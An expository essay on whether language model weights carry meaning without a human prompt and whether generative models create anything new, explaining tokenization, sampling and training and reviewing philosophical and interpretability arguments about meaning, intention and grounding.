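# Whether a Neural Network's Weights Can Hold Meaning Without a Human Prompt, and Whether Generative Models Can Create Anything New

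## What the claim says and how a generative model works

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, audio, code and other kinds of data. The best-known systems are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People often make two claims about these systems together. The first is that a system's neural network is a mass of numbers that mean nothing until somebody types a request and reads the reply. The second is that the system never creates anything, since it has only what people have already made to work with.

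On meaning, Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that the apparent meaningfulness of a model's output is "dependent on human interpretive projection". On creation, Heydon (2026), in *The AI Artist Paradox*, describes without taking sides a common view that AI images are "derivative by definition" because they are based on earlier art. The two ideas appear together in a post by Salvaggio, which Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) summarises as saying that models transform text but do not write it, and that the human-written prompt affects the quality of the response.

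### The two arguments

The meaning argument runs as follows.

1. A model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, only record statistics of the training data.
2. Numbers mean something only to an interpreter.
3. Therefore meaning appears only when a person prompts the model and reads the output.

And the creation argument:

1. The training data, the prompt and a supply of random numbers fix the model's output.
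2. Therefore the model makes nothing new.

Neither argument is valid as it stands. The meaning argument needs a further premise, that the person at the keyboard is the only interpreter who counts. That premise excludes the people who wrote the training text and assumes that no part of the system could act as an interpreter. The creation argument needs the premise that whatever is fixed by the inputs is already in them. The numbers in a long multiplication fix its answer, but someone who works it out may still learn something. How far that comparison helps depends on which of several senses of "new" is meant.

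Some critics are more cautious. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and according to *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), it has become a popular mental model for generative AI in general. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that the value of that critique lies in refusing to infer meaning or communicative intent from fluent text alone. This is a weaker claim than the meaning argument, because fluency could fail to prove meaning even if meaning were present.

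Sceptics about whether generative models can create anything new also disagree with each other. Zappulli argues in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* that machines recombine old ideas, whereas human creativity requires a living body that interacts with the world. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which Sutton, a Turing Award winner, accepts that generative models produce new things. He objects that a pure generator cannot evaluate them, so the good ones are wasted. His objection does not apply to systems with a built-in check, such as the theorem prover AlphaProof. Accepting his argument therefore means rejecting the claim that generative models never produce anything new.

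### Tokens, weights and activations

Before a language model processes a text, a fixed procedure cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match words, but German tokens tend to be smaller. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

The usual way to build the vocabulary of tokens is to find the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, merge it into a new symbol, and repeat. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, do this by hand for the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The same procedure on web text yields a vocabulary of the order of ten thousand tokens, in which the most common words are single tokens. Frequency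 alone determines the merges, so the sceptic's description is correct up to this point. The vocabulary also contains a few symbols that don't stand for words, including a marker for the start of a text.

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, and a network of small computing units transforms these lists layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 from the inputs 3 and 4, and −3 from the inputs 1 and 5. These results, called activations, are temporary and specific to each input, while the weights stay the same. Real units also add a constant, called a bias, and usually apply a further simple operation. Weights and biases together are called parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

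A prompt therefore changes the activations but not the weights. People get this wrong often enough that *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts research techniques for looking inside models to non-expert audiences, includes a quiz question about it. In the question, a user gives a model three labelled examples in a prompt, and the correct answer is that the examples are part of the input and the weights do not change. Since activations exist only when there is an input, the claim about weights without a prompt is about stored numbers, such as those in a file on a disk.

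### From prediction to text

What the network computes is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, after "So long and thanks for" the word "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token in position $t$, $T$ is the length of the text, and the bar means "given". *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) points out that this is an exact law of probability. The model estimates the factors on the right. Adding a prompt $z$ to every condition gives $p(x_t\mid z,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) states the formula in this form.

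A toy model shows how a generative model produces text from probabilities. Suppose that after the start marker, the model assigns "rain" a probability of 0.6 and "sun" 0.4. After "rain", it assigns "falls" 0.7 and "stops" 0.3. After "sun", it assigns "shines" 0.9 and "sets" 0.1. The text ends after the second word, so the model can produce four different texts.

| Text | First step | Second step | Probability of the text |
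|---|---|---|---|
| rain falls | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| rain stops | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| sun shines | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| sun sets | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

To sample, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 gives "rain", and any other number gives "sun". If the first draw is 0.73, the first token is "sun", which is added to the context. If the next draw is 0.25, which is below 0.9, the second token is "shines". The model has produced "sun shines" from a start marker and two random numbers. The process required some starting input to compute on, but no person had to supply even a word. Tewari describes generation from full-size models in the same way, with the first token conditioned on an empty sequence. Finding out what large models produce under such conditions requires experiments.

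Randomness is optional too. A program that always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) makes the toy model print "rain falls" every time. If a program does use random numbers, we can count them as inputs. *Heads or Tails* (2025) uses this to treat a language model under repeated sampling as a deterministic function. Anyone with the same weights, the same start marker and the draws 0.73 and 0.25 will get "sun shines" again. So the first premise of the creation argument is close to true. Strictly, the function takes the weights as input, not the training data, and the weights also depend on the network's design and the random values from which training starts.

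The 0.6 and the 0.4 come from training. In the simplest case, the toy model has one weight for each possible first token, 0.405 for "rain" and 0 for "sun". To get probabilities, the program raises the number e (about 2.718) to each weight, which gives 1.5 and 1, and divides each result by their total, which gives 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and 1/2.5 = 0.4. When a training text begins with "sun", the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts each weight in proportion to its error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for "rain" drops to 0.345, the weight for "sun" rises to 0.06, and the probability of "rain" falls from 0.60 to 0.57. After many texts, six in ten of which begin with "rain", the weights will fluctuate around 0.405 and 0.

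"The weights only record statistics" is a fair description of the toy model, but less clearly a fair description of a large one. With ten thousand tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible contexts of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but Llama 3.1's training text had only about 15 trillion tokens, so a tally of past contexts would have no entry for nearly every long prompt. The network has to produce sensible probabilities for contexts that were not in its training text, using the same weights for all of them. Jurafsky and Martin think models acquire knowledge of language and the world this way, since a good guess at the next word after "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic. Krzanowski replies that associations between tokens, however intricate, are still not semantics. The dispute is over the word "only" in the first premise, and describing the training procedure does not settle it.

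The need to go beyond the training examples also matters to the question of creation. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of a generative model. Tewari compares popular and textbook definitions and lists, among their common elements, that outputs should resemble the training data without duplicating it. Generative models are therefore meant to produce new output in this thin, statistical sense, so the creation argument must rely on a stronger sense of "new".

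Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and pass it repeatedly through a trained network. Each pass removes some of the noise, until a clean picture remains. The process requires the starting noise, but a text prompt to steer it is optional.

### Five places where people contribute

"Without human input" is ambiguous, because people contribute to a generative model's output in at least five places.

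The most obvious human input is the training text. Open language models train mainly on snapshots of the web, along with more carefully chosen material such as books and Wikipedia. If "without human input" means without human writing at any point in the system's history, today's large language models fail the test whether or not anyone types a prompt.

People also design the system. They choose the architecture, the vocabulary procedure, and which pages to filter out. Heydon gives the designers nearly all the credit, arguing that if the generator has no agency of its own, the prompt is "no more than a seed number" and the artist is whoever built the generator. Salvaggio's emphasis on the prompt suggests that more of the credit belongs to the person who writes it. Sceptics who agree that the machine creates nothing can therefore disagree about which human does.

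Feedback during training varies more. After the first stage, which is pure next-token prediction, developers train the model further on instructions with good responses, then on pairs of answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and then on problems with checkable solutions. Jurafsky and Martin note that either humans or another language model may do the choosing. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, stresses how much human work of this kind goes unseen, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, for which 260 physicians annotated 600,000 model outputs. But a model can generate text after the first stage alone, so "without human feedback" describes models that exist.

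*DiffSampling* (2025) defines the prompt as a "commonly human-written prefix". "Commonly" is accurate because another program or model can also write the prompt, and in the toy example the prompt was just a marker. "Without a human prompt" is therefore an ordinary technical condition, and a model can meet it however much human writing its training data contains.

The last stage is the reader's response to the output. Bender (2024) emphasises in *Meaning making with artificial agents* that people are quick to make sense of any language they meet and to imagine a mind behind it. Readers also select outputs, and Sutton observes that a user who keeps the best of several images supplies the evaluation that the generator lacks. A computer can also produce a text, store it and delete it unread, and the meaning argument is about whether that text ever meant anything.

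The conclusion of that argument conflates the prompt with the reader. A person can set up a prompt whose output nobody looks at, or read a text that no person prompted. Since the second premise concerns interpreters, the argument depends on the reader. Typing a request is not interpreting the weights, and the argument gives no reason why a human prompt should matter.

### Meaning, content and reference

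In Krzanowski's sense, an expression is meaningful if it is about something and can be correct or incorrect. Philosophers use "content" to mean what a sign or mental state is about, together with what would make it accurate. For example, "rain is falling" is accurate when rain is falling. Reference is the narrower relation between a word or phrase and the thing it picks out. "Charles Darwin" and "the author of *The Origin of Species*" refer to the same man but differ in content, which is why it can be news to somebody that Darwin wrote the book.

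Meanings also differ in where they come from. A state or sign has original meaning if its meaning does not depend on the meaning of anything else. The usual candidate is a person's thought that it is raining. Derived meaning comes from other meaningful signs or from people's intentions, as the word "rain" gets its meaning from the habits of English speakers. Attributed meaning is what a reader projects onto something that may have none. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* gives a well-known example, in which a wave leaves marks on the shore that happen to spell out verses by Wordsworth. Critics who compare a model's output to those marks are saying that the output's meaning is attributed.

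Derived and attributed meaning are easy to confuse. Krzanowski imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without understanding them, and concludes that the meaning belongs to the observer. The copyist does not have the meaning, but an Egyptologist who misread the copy would be making a mistake, because the reading would not match how ancient scribes used the signs. That looks like derived meaning, which exists before anyone reads the text. If a model's English sentences are like the copied hieroglyphs, and not like the marks on the shore, they could get their meaning from the community of English speakers and have it before anyone reads them.

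Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, try to rule out the first option. They argue that expressions are in themselves just physical objects or events, and that convention alone does not fix what an expression means on a given occasion. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and which one it means depends on the speaker's intention. In their view, a language model has no such intentions, so its output has no literal meaning, even for a reader who finds it clear and learns something true from it. This goes further than the popular claim that a human reader is enough to give the output meaning.

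## Does meaning need someone who means it?

The view that a model's output has no literal meaning comes from an older idea that marks and sounds mean something only if somebody produces them with an intention. The best-known illustration is in Putnam's *Brains in a vat* (1981). An ant crawls across sand, and by chance its trail looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not intend to depict him. We can see the trail as a picture of Churchill, but the trail does not represent him by itself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a version in which the trail looks like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window".

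Putnam adds that intention cannot be the whole explanation. A person who intends a line to depict Churchill must already be able to think about Churchill, and we then need to explain what makes those thoughts refer to him. So anyone who explains the meaning of words by speakers' intentions must also explain how intentions get their content, and that explanation may or may not exclude machines.

### Speaker's meaning and the wave poem

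The philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 paper "Meaning" distinguishes the sense in which spots mean measles from the sense in which a remark means something. By his definition, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to affect an audience partly because the audience recognises that intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he may intend her to believe that John is dead. But he is not telling her so, because the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions.

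Under Grice's definition of what speakers mean, a system with no intentions cannot mean anything. But Grice explained the meaning of sentences through the intentions with which people generally use them. A follower of Grice can therefore say that a model means nothing by "rain is falling", although the sentence still means in English that rain is falling. Showing that the output itself is meaningless takes a further argument.

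In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argue that marks made by accident are not words and only look like them. In their example, a walker finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" on a beach, and then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below it. The walker can suppose that somebody intended the marks or decide that they are an accident. Knapp and Michaels also considered computers, and said that the example does not settle whether computers can use language, because that depends on whether computers can have intentions. The example is therefore an argument against language models only if we already know that they have no intentions.

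A wave also differs from a model in that it produces a readable sentence only by fluke, while a model does so almost every time because of how training has set its weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reserve the comparison with sand and wind for simpler programs, such as one that picks each word at random and happens to produce a sentence.

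Literary critics still argue about the wave poem. According to *What if?*, Michaels has maintained since 1982 that anyone who reads is dealing with an author's intention. An awkward consequence, according to *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, is that if nobody can read any other way, it makes no sense to ask whether we should read this way. Ryan Heuser, quoted in *Do LLMs normalise or idealise?*, refuses to return to "the abandoned grounds of authorial intentionality" and wants to place generated texts in their social and historical context. Knapp and Michaels would reply that this advice on how to interpret a text assumes there is a text to interpret.

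### The Chinese Room

In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment (1980), a person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the person answers written questions as well as a native speaker would, but understands none of the Chinese. A computer running a program also just follows formal rules, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

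The systems reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that somebody might carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding Chinese themselves. The two sides then have different intuitions about the same case, and the thought experiment can't settle which is right.

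In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they argue that this is because its rulebook is too primitive. It has no model of how the concepts of Chinese relate to each other, while a large language model has something like one. But the rulebook could consist of a language model's weights, with instructions for multiplying and adding them. Searle would say that a person who worked through it by hand still understood nothing, and in this case disputing his conclusion requires the systems reply.

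Even if Searle is right that whatever produces the answers doesn't understand them, that doesn't make the answers meaningless. The slips of paper that leave the room carry Chinese sentences, which readers outside can understand or misunderstand.

Searle distinguishes original from derived intentionality, a distinction much like the one between original and derived meaning. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something (intending to do something is only one example). In his view, thoughts have original intentionality, while words, maps and the states of computers have the derived kind.

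Daniel Dennett denies that even human thoughts have original intentionality in Searle's sense. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he describes a vending machine that accepts American quarters and is then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin works equally well. Accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the United States, but it is the machine's function in Panama. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what its inner state detects depends on what the machine is for. Dennett thinks the same is true of brains, except that their functions come from natural selection.

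A defender of Searle can fairly object to calling human meaning "derived", because natural selection has no intentions and so cannot give meaning to a brain the way an engineer gives it to a machine. But if human thoughts get their content from selection, then content can come from a process in which nobody means anything, and we would need an argument to show that training a network cannot be such a process.

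### The argument from "bat" and "boot"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not rely on the Chinese Room. Their argument is as follows.

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable communicative intentions and related attitudes.
2. Large language models have no such attitudes.
3. Therefore the outputs of large language models have no literal meaning.

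The argument that meaning requires a speaker's intentions begins with ambiguity. Suppose that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to mean the sports equipment, and on that reading her sentence is true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If they are right, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though another reading suited the situation better. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman.

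In these examples, someone intends one of the meanings that English already provides. It doesn't follow that a sentence has no meaning when nobody intends a particular one. We could say instead that, unlike a random scratch, the sentence has two possible meanings.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to close this gap with the word "boot", which Canadian and British speakers use differently. A speaker has to latch on to one community's conventions, and without an intention, they argue, nothing determines which conventions apply. They accept that conventions also limit intentions. Among Canadians in Toronto, Sita cannot use "boot" to mean part of a car, because she has no reason to expect her listeners to understand her. But a speaker's intention may not be the only thing that can tie a sentence to a language. A model's training text could tie its sentences to English, or its designers' purposes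 could, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests.

Hardly anyone consciously picks a language before speaking, but the attitudes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require can be implicit. Sita implicitly believes that "bat" has two meanings if she has two concepts that correspond to the word, one for each kind of bat. She implicitly intends the animal if the thought that causes her to speak contains her concept of the animal. The premise about models is therefore partly empirical, because we can check whether a model has separate internal states for the two kinds of bat and whether those states affect its output.

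They give several reasons for thinking that models have no such states:

- The procedure that cuts text into tokens follows frequency and loses track of which units are meaningful.
- The same kind of network can train on protein data or brain scans, so nothing about it marks its numbers as standing for words.
- Training is for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs would be about tokens.
- Random sampling can produce contradictory answers to the same question. When Sita tells somebody how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU, the sentences she chooses between all express the same belief.
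- "Bat" has the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat is in question.

Some of these points are weak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a model splits "How" into three letters, but Baptista and colleagues explain that the most common English words are single tokens. The point about proteins is true of the network's design, but a protein model and a chatbot have different weights after training. The claim about the vector is more specific, and researchers can test it.

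If outputs are meaningless, we need to know why they seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply "ersatz" meaning, which rests on the pretence that a competent speaker of English produced the text. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot may answer that a bat is a mammal that can. Readers take "bat" to be the animal because this makes the answer relevant and likely to teach them something. On this account, there is no fact about what "bat" means there, so a reader who took it to be sports equipment would not, strictly, have misunderstood. That is hard to accept, but the account does explain how we can learn from meaningless text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use such text themselves when they take a figure for the average height of a five-year-old from ChatGPT.

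### Does "bat" always have the same vector?

A language model first looks up each token in a table, where the entry for "bat", its input embedding, is the same in every context. The layers that follow mix in information from earlier tokens through attention, a calculation that determines how much each earlier token contributes.

In a toy version with two numbers per word, "bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "cricket" as (0, 2), and a layer adds half of the earlier word's vector to the later word's. "Bat" then becomes (2, 1) after "cave" and (1, 2) after "cricket". The next layer therefore receives different numbers in the two cases, so the model can produce different words.

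In a chatbot, only earlier tokens can affect the activations at a later one, so if a text begins "A bat", the activations at "bat" cannot reflect anything that follows. But in the example about flying mammals, the question comes first, so "mammals" and "fly" can affect the activations from which the model produces "bat".

*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used invented words to test how models handle ambiguity. Some were artificial homonyms, which combined the meanings of two existing words as "bat" does, and others were artificial general terms, which covered narrower ones as "animal" covers "dog". The experimenters added a word that pointed to one of the meanings, then measured the activations at the end of the sentence. The activations for homonyms moved closer to one meaning, mainly in the middle layers, while those for general terms stayed unspecific. The activations therefore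 reflected the difference between a word with two meanings and a word with one broad meaning. When the sentence gave no clue, the activations for homonyms were closer to the more frequent meaning.

Tests with real words support the same conclusion. In *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025), pairwise comparisons of uses of "bat" clearly separated the animal from the sports equipment in all the models. With "bank", the models tended to confuse the financial institution with the verb for depositing money. These two uses are close in meaning but are different parts of speech, so the models were not just sorting by grammar.

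The claim that "bat" has one vector whatever it means is therefore false of the activations that lead to the output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a model can tell two uses apart without knowing what either is about. Somebody who knew only which words tend to appear near "bat" could sort the sentences correctly without having heard of mammals or cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general argument, that a language with the same grammar as English but different meanings would produce the same weights, does not depend on the mistake about vectors.

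### Planning a rhyme

An implicit intention also requires an internal state that leads to the output in the right way. A model produces one token at a time, so it may have no internal states that concern what it will write later. Researchers have looked for such states while models write rhyming verse, where it helps to choose the last word of a line before the words that lead up to it.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning if it represents a future token early on and this representation causally influences the tokens leading up to that token. The motivating example is an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before the model had produced any of the next line, representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers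 suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the output changed.

Later studies differ on how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds a difference between small and large models. The experimenters altered the internal features connected with a rhyme and checked whether the words before it also changed. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, those words changed no more than they do under ordinary random sampling. In models with 8 and 14 billion, they changed more.

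Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read the coming rhyme from a model's activations at the end of the first line. The probe worked in all three families of models they tested. They then swapped activations between runs to see which ones affected the rhyme. The activations at the end of the line made a real difference only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line, although the same information was available at the line's end. Information can thus be present in a network without affecting what the network does, so studies that only read activations may find plans where there are none.

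A plan to end a line with "rabbit" also falls short of an intention to tell somebody something. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Williams compared such states with the features philosophers consider marks of an intention. The states can guide the output, have abstract content, and concern words at least ten tokens away. But they show too little commitment, because a rhyme the model does not use still influences the line. Williams concludes that if they are intentions, they are not intentions in the human sense.

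Friedman and Duede doubt that this difference is real, since people who plan well also keep a plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out plan A. They think studying one internal state on its own cannot settle such questions. For example, a probe may find a state that correlates with true statements, but the model might believe those statements or only be assuming them for the task. In a person, we would distinguish belief from assumption by varying the stakes and the evidence and watching what the person does.

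### Judging by behaviour

According to interpretationism, which Dennett and Donald Davidson developed, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances it can make them in (its power), and how easy they are to work out (its tractability).

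A desire for coffee is a good explanation of why a friend buys coffee. It predicts that the friend will want less after several cups and may want more tomorrow, which nobody could work out from atomic physics. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is tractable but has little power, because we have no independent way of telling when the apple has the desire. Beliefs can also be a poor explanation of behavior, even a tempting one. The hypothesis that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, looks up stock responses predicts its failures better than the hypothesis that it has beliefs, though somebody who talks to it might come away convinced that it does.

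Language models do better on this test than ELIZA. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The weights explain this answer in principle, but nobody can predict it from billions of weights. We can predict it easily if we suppose that the model believes Lu is a history professor. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that interpretationists have reason to credit models with beliefs, desires and intentions. In that case, model outputs could be meaningful even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that meaning requires intentions. This conclusion depends on interpretationism, which not all philosophers accept.

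In 1981, Ned Block gave the classic reason for rejecting interpretationism. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would behave like an intelligent person, so interpretationists seem to have to credit it with a mind, although it only looks up replies. This is a good objection to the theory, but language models are not lookup tables. A table covering even twenty-token contexts would need vastly more entries than a model has weights.

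Inconsistency is a more practical problem. A model may invent the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, but if it then says Lu's office is in Cambridge, it is still useful to hypothesize that the model has a false belief. Lederman and Mahowald accept that a model that gave wildly inconsistent answers about everything would have no beliefs at all. Whether a model has beliefs can therefore vary from one model to another.

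Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to the idea of minds in machines, argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models meet key conditions of the main theories of representation. They think we have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but perfect access to what happens inside the models. Friedman and Duede instead recommend studying what models do in many settings and largely leaving aside whether they have mental states.

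### Understanding and consciousness

None of these arguments depends on consciousness, although people often assume that is what machines lack. Krzanowski argues that consciousness would not be enough to give a model meaning of its own. The copyist of hieroglyphs is conscious and draws them on purpose, but still does not know what they mean. On this view, models lack epistemic commitment, which means they have no states that can be right or wrong for the system itself. Krzanowski allows that a complex enough organisation might in principle produce such states, but sees nothing in current models that would. Krzanowski argues in support that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce nonsense just as fluently. This is probably true, but a child who heard only nonsense would not learn to talk sense either, so the example does not distinguish models from people.

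Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi hold that understanding does not require consciousness. They distinguish the structure of meaning from the experience of it. Once mathematicians had defined a group, a kind of algebraic structure, the definition had many consequences nobody had yet thought of. A system that responds to such structure understands it, in their sense, even if it experiences nothing. Their example is a model that translates an unpublished poem.

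They also cite studies in which combinations of concepts violate classical probability theory, much as entangled particles do in physics. This is weak evidence of understanding, because a model trained to imitate human word choice could reproduce such patterns without understanding anything. Their main argument is that a system which reproduces every behaviour that goes with understanding is not just simulating it. Searle denies this, so it will not persuade anyone who accepts his Chinese Room argument.

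M. Beatrice Fazi also argues that there can be meaning without intention. As Denson explains in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Fazi thinks models produce real language because they combine their material into a coherent whole, much as Kant thought the mind does. Fazi accepts that the words do not refer to anything outside the model, so the model has only "a world" of its own. Denson objects that it may not make sense to speak of a world entirely separate from ours, and that if a model's words mean anything, they are about the same world we talk about.

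## Can text alone connect words to the world?

If a model's words are about the same world as ours, something has to connect them to it. People can see bats, pick them up and point them out to each other. A model trained only on text can't learn in any of these ways which words go with which things, and some critics think this alone shows that its words mean nothing.

### Learning from a dictionary

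In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters we look up is defined only by more characters. This is difficult even for someone who already speaks another language, although cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages with little else to go on. Harnad thinks they succeed only because they know a first language and know what the world is like. A learner with no first language would go from characters to other characters forever, and he thinks a computer that manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position.

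His solution starts with the senses. Seeing a horse produces an internal copy of the shape it casts on the retina, and comparing such copies lets us judge how alike two horses look. To recognise something as a horse, we also need a representation that keeps only the features that separate horses from everything else. The word "horse" is connected to horses because it is attached to this second representation. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, we can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and somebody who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from that definition.

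Most words could therefore get their grounding from other words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader must already know to work out the rest of a dictionary. If the dictionary defines "large" as "not small" and "small" as "not large", the reader must learn one of the two some other way. The reader needs to know at least one word from every such circle of definitions, however long, and can then work out all the others.

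Harnad was criticizing the AI of his day, which mostly followed explicit rules for handling symbols. He suggested neural networks as part of the solution because they could learn which features distinguish horses. But he had in mind networks that receive sensory input and feedback about the right names. A language model receives neither, so it doesn't fit his proposal even though it is a neural network.

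### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

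By "form", Bender and Koller mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Their argument is as follows.

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and communicative intentions, which are about things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. Therefore a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

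Picking out a coconut from other objects is a harder and better test of this argument than the bear. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears because the web has plenty of it, whereas the islanders' messages had none. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) uses the coconut test to summarise the problem. Knowing which words tend to occur near "coconut" doesn't help the octopus, since it doesn't know what those words refer to either.

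The third premise is doubtful as a general principle. Piantadosi and Hill point out that we can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, although the measurements do not contain gravity. This works because gravity produced the movement. Similarly, human concepts produced the text, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the text. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. It had never received data on zinc ions, yet it often arranged a protein's parts correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

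Bender and Koller can reply that this recovers only a pattern. A learner with enough travel writing might notice that neighbouring cities tend to appear in the same passages, and so draw a rough map of Europe. The name "Oslo" would be in about the right place relative to "Rome", but that would not settle whether the name refers to the actual city.

### What kind of grounding?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask Harnad's question about vectors. They distinguish five things that people call grounding.

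| Kind of grounding | What a representation of dogs connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements represented in the same system |
| Relational | Representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. This objection also applies to Harnad's own proposal. If the word "horse" gets its meaning from a visual representation, we still need to know what makes that representation about horses. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

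According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and was selected for carrying that information. Certain neurons in the visual cortex, for example, respond to edges, and natural selection kept them because detecting edges was useful. The selection condition explains how a state can be wrong. If a drawing makes these neurons respond to an edge that isn't there, they misrepresent the scene, because they were selected to detect edges. Smoke from a smoke machine isn't an error in this sense, because smoke was never selected to indicate fire.

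Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because people write about what they see and that text shapes the models' weights. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it. A defender of Harnad can object that we understand a description of uranium only because we learned words like "metal" and "heavy" from experience, whereas a model has learned no words that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models differ from us in depending entirely on other people's contact with the world. They claim only that some of a model's internal states are about things, not that models understand anything.

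The second condition is harder to meet because the immediate goal of training is to predict tokens. Their main argument therefore concerns the later stage, when developers train a model on people's preferences. If the model gives two answers to a question about the capital of Australia, Canberra and Sydney, and judges prefer the accurate one, training makes "Canberra" more likely and "Sydney" less likely. This favours internal states that help the model produce accurate answers, and which answers are accurate depends on facts about Australia.

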